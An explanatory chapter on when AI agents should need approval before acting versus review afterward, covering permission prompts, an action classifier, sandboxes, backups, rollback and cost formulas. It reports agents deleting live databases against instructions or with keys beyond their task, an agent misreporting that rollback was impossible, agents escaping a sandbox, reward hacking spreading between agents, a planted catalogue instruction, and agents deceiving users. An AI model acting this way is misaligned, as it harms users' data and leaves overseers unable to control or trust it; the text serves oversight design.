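Tests of what a model can do are more reliable than tests of how it will behave. If a model breaks into a well-defended computer during a test, it has that ability, even if it detected that it was being tested. A failure is less informative, because the model may have held back. The hacking test in Executive Order 14409 measures an ability, so success on it is a better reason to refuse a release than good behaviour in a test is to permit one.

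Liability under negligence is also weaker when a model behaves differently on tasks that look like tests, since a developer may cite good test results as proof that it took care. A court would have to decide whether the developer should have trusted those results. Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem because the tasks are genuine and less likely to look like tests. It can reveal misbehaviour that every test missed, but only after people have started to rely on the model.

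## When AI agents should act first and be reviewed afterward

A developer releases a model once, but an agent built on it can take hundreds of actions in an hour, such as editing files, running commands and placing orders. If a person has to approve each action, the agent can work only as fast as that person can review them, but if the person checks only afterward, the harm may have already happened. Stock markets and banks faced this problem earlier, when computers began to trade shares and move money faster than anybody could watch.

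### Share trading and payments

On August 1, 2012, a software error at the American trading firm Knight Capital lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC (2013), which regulates American share trading, traced the error to Knight's order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight didn't mean to use and had broken in 2005 by moving some code. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code incorrectly. Some orders then triggered the broken function, which couldn't detect when an order was complete, so the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212.

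Reviewing the trades afterward did little for Knight. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly mistaken prices, but the New York Stock Exchange did so for only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30 percent. The people on the other side of the remaining trades had dealt in good faith and may already have resold their shares. Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, and the loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

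SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to control such risks before their orders reach the market. The rule is meant to protect other traders and the financial system as well as the broker, according to *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*, a note by the law firm Seward & Kissel. Knight didn't compare the 4 million orders leaving its router with the 212 that customers had placed. It also didn't connect the account that received the shares to an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

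Weak liability can't explain the missing checks, because everybody knew who was responsible and Knight bore a loss almost forty times the penalty. The SEC's explanation is that the firm had never asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Automatic detection wasn't enough to prevent the loss either. Before the market opened that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

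The checks that Rule 15c3-5 requires are a form of approval, but a computer applies them in a fraction of a second and no person reads the order. Stock markets therefore avoid most of the delay that approval usually causes, and cancel trades only for the few errors that get through.

Payment systems make a similar division. If a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder can dispute the charge weeks later, and the bank can take the money back from the shop's bank. Card networks can therefore accept most payments within seconds, after an automatic check. But some customers dispute valid charges, and the shop then loses both the goods and the money.

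The sender of an instant bank transfer usually can't get it back, because the recipient can move the money on within minutes. Banks therefore check more before sending one. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the recipient's name matches the account and warn the customer if it doesn't. British banks can hold a payment they suspect of fraud for up to four business days. For the same reason, a company can more safely let an AI agent pay bills on its own by card than by instant transfer.

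### Permission prompts

The simplest way to require approval from an AI agent's user is a permission prompt. The agent proposes a command, and the program running the agent displays it and waits for the user to accept or refuse. After an accepted command runs, the agent reads the result and proposes the next one. Users can often choose to accept all later commands of the same kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked by default before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). Users therefore couldn't start a long task and walk away.

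After enough permission prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they accept, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users accept 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9 percent of commands.

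An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5 percent did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

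Many users also weaken or remove the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule to accept certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, in place of the prompts, for most individual and small-team users. In auto mode a separate program, the classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and did equally well late in a session.

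Auto mode is still approval before action, but the approver is a classifier, which is fast and doesn't tire. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in a good result. Apollo Research, an outside firm, found attacks that the classifier missed, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in people and tasks may explain part of the gap.

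People review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though some of these rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind rather than danger. A plan covers many commands, so a user can reasonably spend several minutes reviewing it.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do, but they also let it act without approving each action in more of their sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces a study by Anthropic, reports that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from the same study that newer users accepted every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this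 share passed 40 percent by 750 sessions.

Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The strategy seems sensible if users notice bad actions in time, but a count of interruptions can't show how many they miss. Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. In three months, the longest uninterrupted turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for that long, so review afterward has to rely on records.

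### Logs, sandboxes, snapshots and rollback

A log records each action with its time, the agent that took it and the result. It doesn't prevent faults by itself, but reviewers need it to find which of 500 actions caused a fault and what to reverse.

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach. For example, a programmer can give an agent a copy of a project, let it change files only in that copy and block its access to the internet. When the agent finishes, the programmer compares the copy with the original and keeps the good changes. Anthropic notes that a sandbox takes work to maintain because somebody has to reconfigure it for each new capability. Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from an offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

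Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers daily copies of data that last 6 days, weekly copies that last 27 and monthly copies that last 89, according to its guide *Backups*. If an agent deletes a table at six in the evening and the last copy dates from midnight, restoring that copy also loses 18 hours of good records. Railway's *Postgres backups restores* describes how the database also saves a running record of every change, so the user can restore it to the minute before the deletion.

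To roll back an agent's changes, the user stops the agent, finds the first bad action in the log and picks a copy of the data from just before it. Railway then prepares a new storage volume with the old data and keeps the current one, so the user can review the change before it takes effect. Someone may also have to redo the good work done since that copy was made.

Restoring a backup can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a system called GoEX that treated such actions separately. They argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. GoEX would therefore let an agent act, show the user the result and offer to undo it. For a database, it would hold the changes until the user confirmed or cancelled them. For an online service,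 it would look for a second command that reversed the first. If an action couldn't be reversed, GoEX would try to limit the damage in advance by restricting what the agent could access.

Later designs undo actions without waiting for a person. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services that Yinfang Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, reverses a group of repair steps if they worsen the service's health. SagaLLM, which Edward Chang and Longling Geng proposed the same year, pairs the steps of a plan with steps that compensate for them, so an agent that has booked a hotel would cancel the booking if the flight turned out to be full. Compensation may still leave a loss, such as a cancellation fee. Automatic reversal also works only if a program can measure whether things got worse, which is easier when a website has stopped responding than when a report contains a subtle mistake.

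### Deleted databases

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives a detailed account. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its login details. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at the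 cloud provider Railway, which took nine seconds.

Several protections failed together. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and didn't know it also allowed deletion. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so they disappeared too, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy.

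The agent later listed the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model's explanation of its own actions can be plausible but wrong, so a reviewer should rely on the record of commands instead.

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to recover a volume deleted through its website, but a deletion through the API, which programs use, was immediate and permanent. An employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum about an earlier deletion that April. People therefore had more protection than programs, even though programs could delete data in seconds.

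Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway restored the PocketOS data and extended the 48-hour period to API deletions. Railway also said it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. But recovering the data couldn't undo the disruption its loss had already caused. Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know the data could be recovered. Customers had meanwhile arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane had spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories and emails.

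*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents, most of them much milder than the dramatic cases that attracted attention. About 41 percent involved no real damage, 38 percent a recoverable loss, and 17 percent damage that was hard to recover from. The remaining 3.4 percent, or 121 reports, involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, a language model sorted them, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a small mistake, so the reports can't show how often agents go wrong. They do suggest that most failures are easy to fix and that a small share can't be fixed.

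### A rule for each action

A company doesn't have to choose one control for everything an agent does. Suppose b is the chance that an action is bad, and h is the harm that a bad action does if nobody stops or undoes it. Requiring approval costs

C + b(1 − A)h

on average, where C is the cost of approval including the delay, and A is the share of bad actions that the approver stops. Letting the agent act and reviewing afterward costs

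M + b[(1 − RU)h + RK]

M is the cost of logging and review, R is the share of bad actions that the reviewer finds in time, and U is the share of the harm from those actions that undoing them removes. K is the cost of undoing one bad action, like k in the two-period model. R times U is the share of all harm that later review removes.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. One action in 1,000 is bad (b = 0.001). Approval costs $2 and stops 80 percent of bad actions. Logging and review cost $0.10 per action and catch 90 percent of bad actions in time to undo 95 percent of their harm, which costs $50 for each action caught. In the last two rows, the harm can't be undone, so nobody pays the $50.

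| Action | Approval | Later review | No control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $1,000, mostly reversible | $2.20 | $0.29 | $1.00 |
| Harm of $1 million, irreversible | $202 | $1,000.10 | $1,000 |
| The same, with a tired approver who stops only a tenth of bad actions | $902 | $1,000.10 | $1,000 |

For the $1,000 action, approval costs more than having no control. If an agent took 500 such actions, approvals would cost $1,000 and prevent about $400 of expected harm. For the irreversible action, approval saves almost $800 each time, but most of this saving disappears if the approver has stopped reading. The tired approver in the table is only a little worse than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

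Comparing the two formulas shows that approval is cheaper than later review if

bh(A − RU) > C − M − bRK

The left side is the extra harm that approval prevents, and the right side is its extra cost. In the first row, later review removes 85.5 percent of the harm (0.9 × 0.95), while approval prevents only 80 percent. Since approval also costs more, later review is better for any value of h. Approval would be cheaper once h passed about $5,300 if undoing removed only half of the harm, or $2,375 if undoing were impossible.

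Besides knowing that an action could do great harm, a company needs to know whether its reviewers would find a bad action in time and how much of the harm they could then reverse. Large harms are often irreversible, so it would be a mistake to apply a U of 95 percent to them because small ones have been easy to fix.

Approval can be cheaper than later review when it is automated. Suppose a classifier costs $0.02 per action and stops 89 percent of bad actions. For the $1,000 action, the total cost is $0.13, less than half that of later review. For an equally reversible harm of $100,000, the classifier alone costs about $11 and later review alone about $14.60. Using both costs about $1.70, because the reviewer handles only the 11 percent of bad actions that get past the classifier. This assumes that the reviewer is just as good at finding those actions. The gain is smaller if an attack fools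 both.

The rule also leaves out the loss when an approver wrongly refuses a good action. That loss is small if the agent can find another way to do the task, as Claude usually does after a block, and larger if the work stops until somebody returns to the computer.

Some engineers already divide their work in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how one engineer, Kai, runs several agents at once and checks on them when he needs to. When an agent's work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing each action before it runs. Anthropic also advises people to review actions themselves before high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on. In auto mode, the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

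The name of a command often doesn't reveal which control it needs. Discarding changes to a file is harmless if a saved copy exists, but otherwise the changes are lost permanently. Sending code to a private repository is routine, while sending the same code to a public one could leak it. Auto mode now checks whether there is unsaved work and who can see the destination before it allows such commands. These checks take little effort and give the classifier more information about U than the command does.

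### Errors that repeat and spread

The formulas treat each action separately, but one cause can make many actions go wrong together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a factory, with a limit of 50,000 rupees per order. A seller's catalogue page contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's offers as unavailable. The agent obeys and buys from that seller forty times before the monthly review, at 20 percent above the market price. If every order were at the limit, the factory would overpay by a total of about 333,000 rupees.

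A clerk who misread the page might have made one bad purchase before somebody mentioned it. The limit per order didn't help, because each order looked acceptable on its own. A limit of 500,000 rupees on total spending between reviews would have helped, because the agent could have made only ten orders at the maximum price before it had to stop.

Darapaneni and colleagues put this into a model in which a company approves some of an agent's actions and leaves a share z unreviewed. In the notation used here, the average cost per action is

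C(1 − z) + bhz(1 + βz)

where β measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. Approval in this model stops every bad action. Without spreading, β is zero, and the company should approve nothing if the expected harm bh is below C and everything if it is above. With spreading, the best share to leave unreviewed is

z = (C − bh)/(2βbh)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Suppose approval costs $2, the expected harm of one unreviewed action is $0.60, and β is 1.5. The company should then leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed, although with no spreading it would have left them all. If the expected harm is $1.60, it should leave only 8 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet estimated these quantities for a real agent, so the model is a reason to check a sample of cheap actions and not a guide to how many.

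Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models to study reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Other experiments that varied only what an agent saw suggest that agents were copying their neighbours rather than cheating for a shared reason.

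Rejecting a cheat afterward gave little protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, where the shared record was empty (70 percent, against 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work). A reviewer who finds a bad action therefore needs to remove it from the record that other agents read. When agents work together, it may also be worth checking each agent's work before the others can see it, even if each piece could do little harm by itself.

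Repeated errors can be easier to spot in later review. A reviewer who sees forty orders together, all from the same expensive seller, is more likely to notice something odd than an approver who sees one order at a time.

### When review comes too late or backups fail

R counts only the bad actions that the reviewer finds in time, and the time available may be very short. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute while the error lasted. A reviewer who read the log every evening would have had an R of zero.

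Suppose the harm is $10,000 and mostly reversible, and the other numbers stay the same. Later review costs $1.60 per action if it finds 90 percent of bad actions in time, but about $9.20 if it finds only 10 percent. Approval costs $4.00 per action in both cases.

Letting the agent act but delaying the irreversible part gains time. When an agent deletes data on Railway, the data disappears from its view at once, so the work can continue, but Railway keeps the data for 48 hours. An email program can hold a message for a minute before sending it. The delay does little harm when nobody needs the final effect immediately. It wouldn't have worked for Knight's orders, because customers wanted their shares at the current price, so a trading firm needs automatic limits that stop its software within seconds.

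Delay gives no protection if nobody checks the agent's actions during it, or if the agent hides what it did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively. METR looked for such cases, so the proportion doesn't describe agents in general. But if an agent can edit its own log, the reviewer may find nothing wrong, and R will be lowest for the actions that matter most. The agent should be able to add to the log but not change existing entries.

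The formula also treats U as a fixed number, but at PocketOS the bad action destroyed the nearest backups along with the data. A company that estimated U from ordinary mistakes, such as a deleted table, would have been far too optimistic about the deletion of a whole volume.

Deleting backups, changing how long the company keeps them and switching off a log should need approval even if they do no immediate harm, because they make later mistakes harder to reverse. The company can enforce this without a prompt by giving the agent a separate key that doesn't allow it to delete backups. A tired user then can't approve the deletion by accident. Restoring data may need the same care. Railway warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones, so an agent that tries to fix a mistake by restoring a month-old backup could delete last week's.

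### Agents with different error rates

The chance that an action is bad, b, differs greatly between agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal explains that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with repeated runs. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using, without reporting it.

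| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large for that.

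These percentages aren't estimates of b, because a run contains many actions and Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat. But suppose the agents' rates in ordinary work differed in the same proportion, and b was 0.001 for the agent that cheated least. If undoing removes half of the harm, approval is cheaper than later review for that agent once the harm passes about $5,300. At five times that rate, which is roughly Claude Fable 5.2's, the threshold is about $960. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose rate is 78 times as high, approval would be cheaper for any bad action worth undoing, because the reviewer would pay the $50 so often.

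A company's permission policy for one model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the tasks stay the same. Switching to a more reliable model can also save more money than changing the control. For the reversible $1,000 action, later review costs $0.29 with the most reliable agent and about $15 with the least reliable one.

The ranking also depends on which danger matters most. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, but cheated more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The factory in the purchasing example should care more about resistance to hidden instructions, while a company that uses an agent to pass software tests should care more about cheating.

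A company can estimate b for its own tasks from its logs, but it needs a large number of logged actions. If a thorough reviewer finds nothing wrong in 3,000 independent actions, b is probably below one in 1,000. That is enough evidence to stop requiring approval for actions that do little harm. But it is very weak evidence about a rare action, such as deleting a volume, which may not appear in the log even once.
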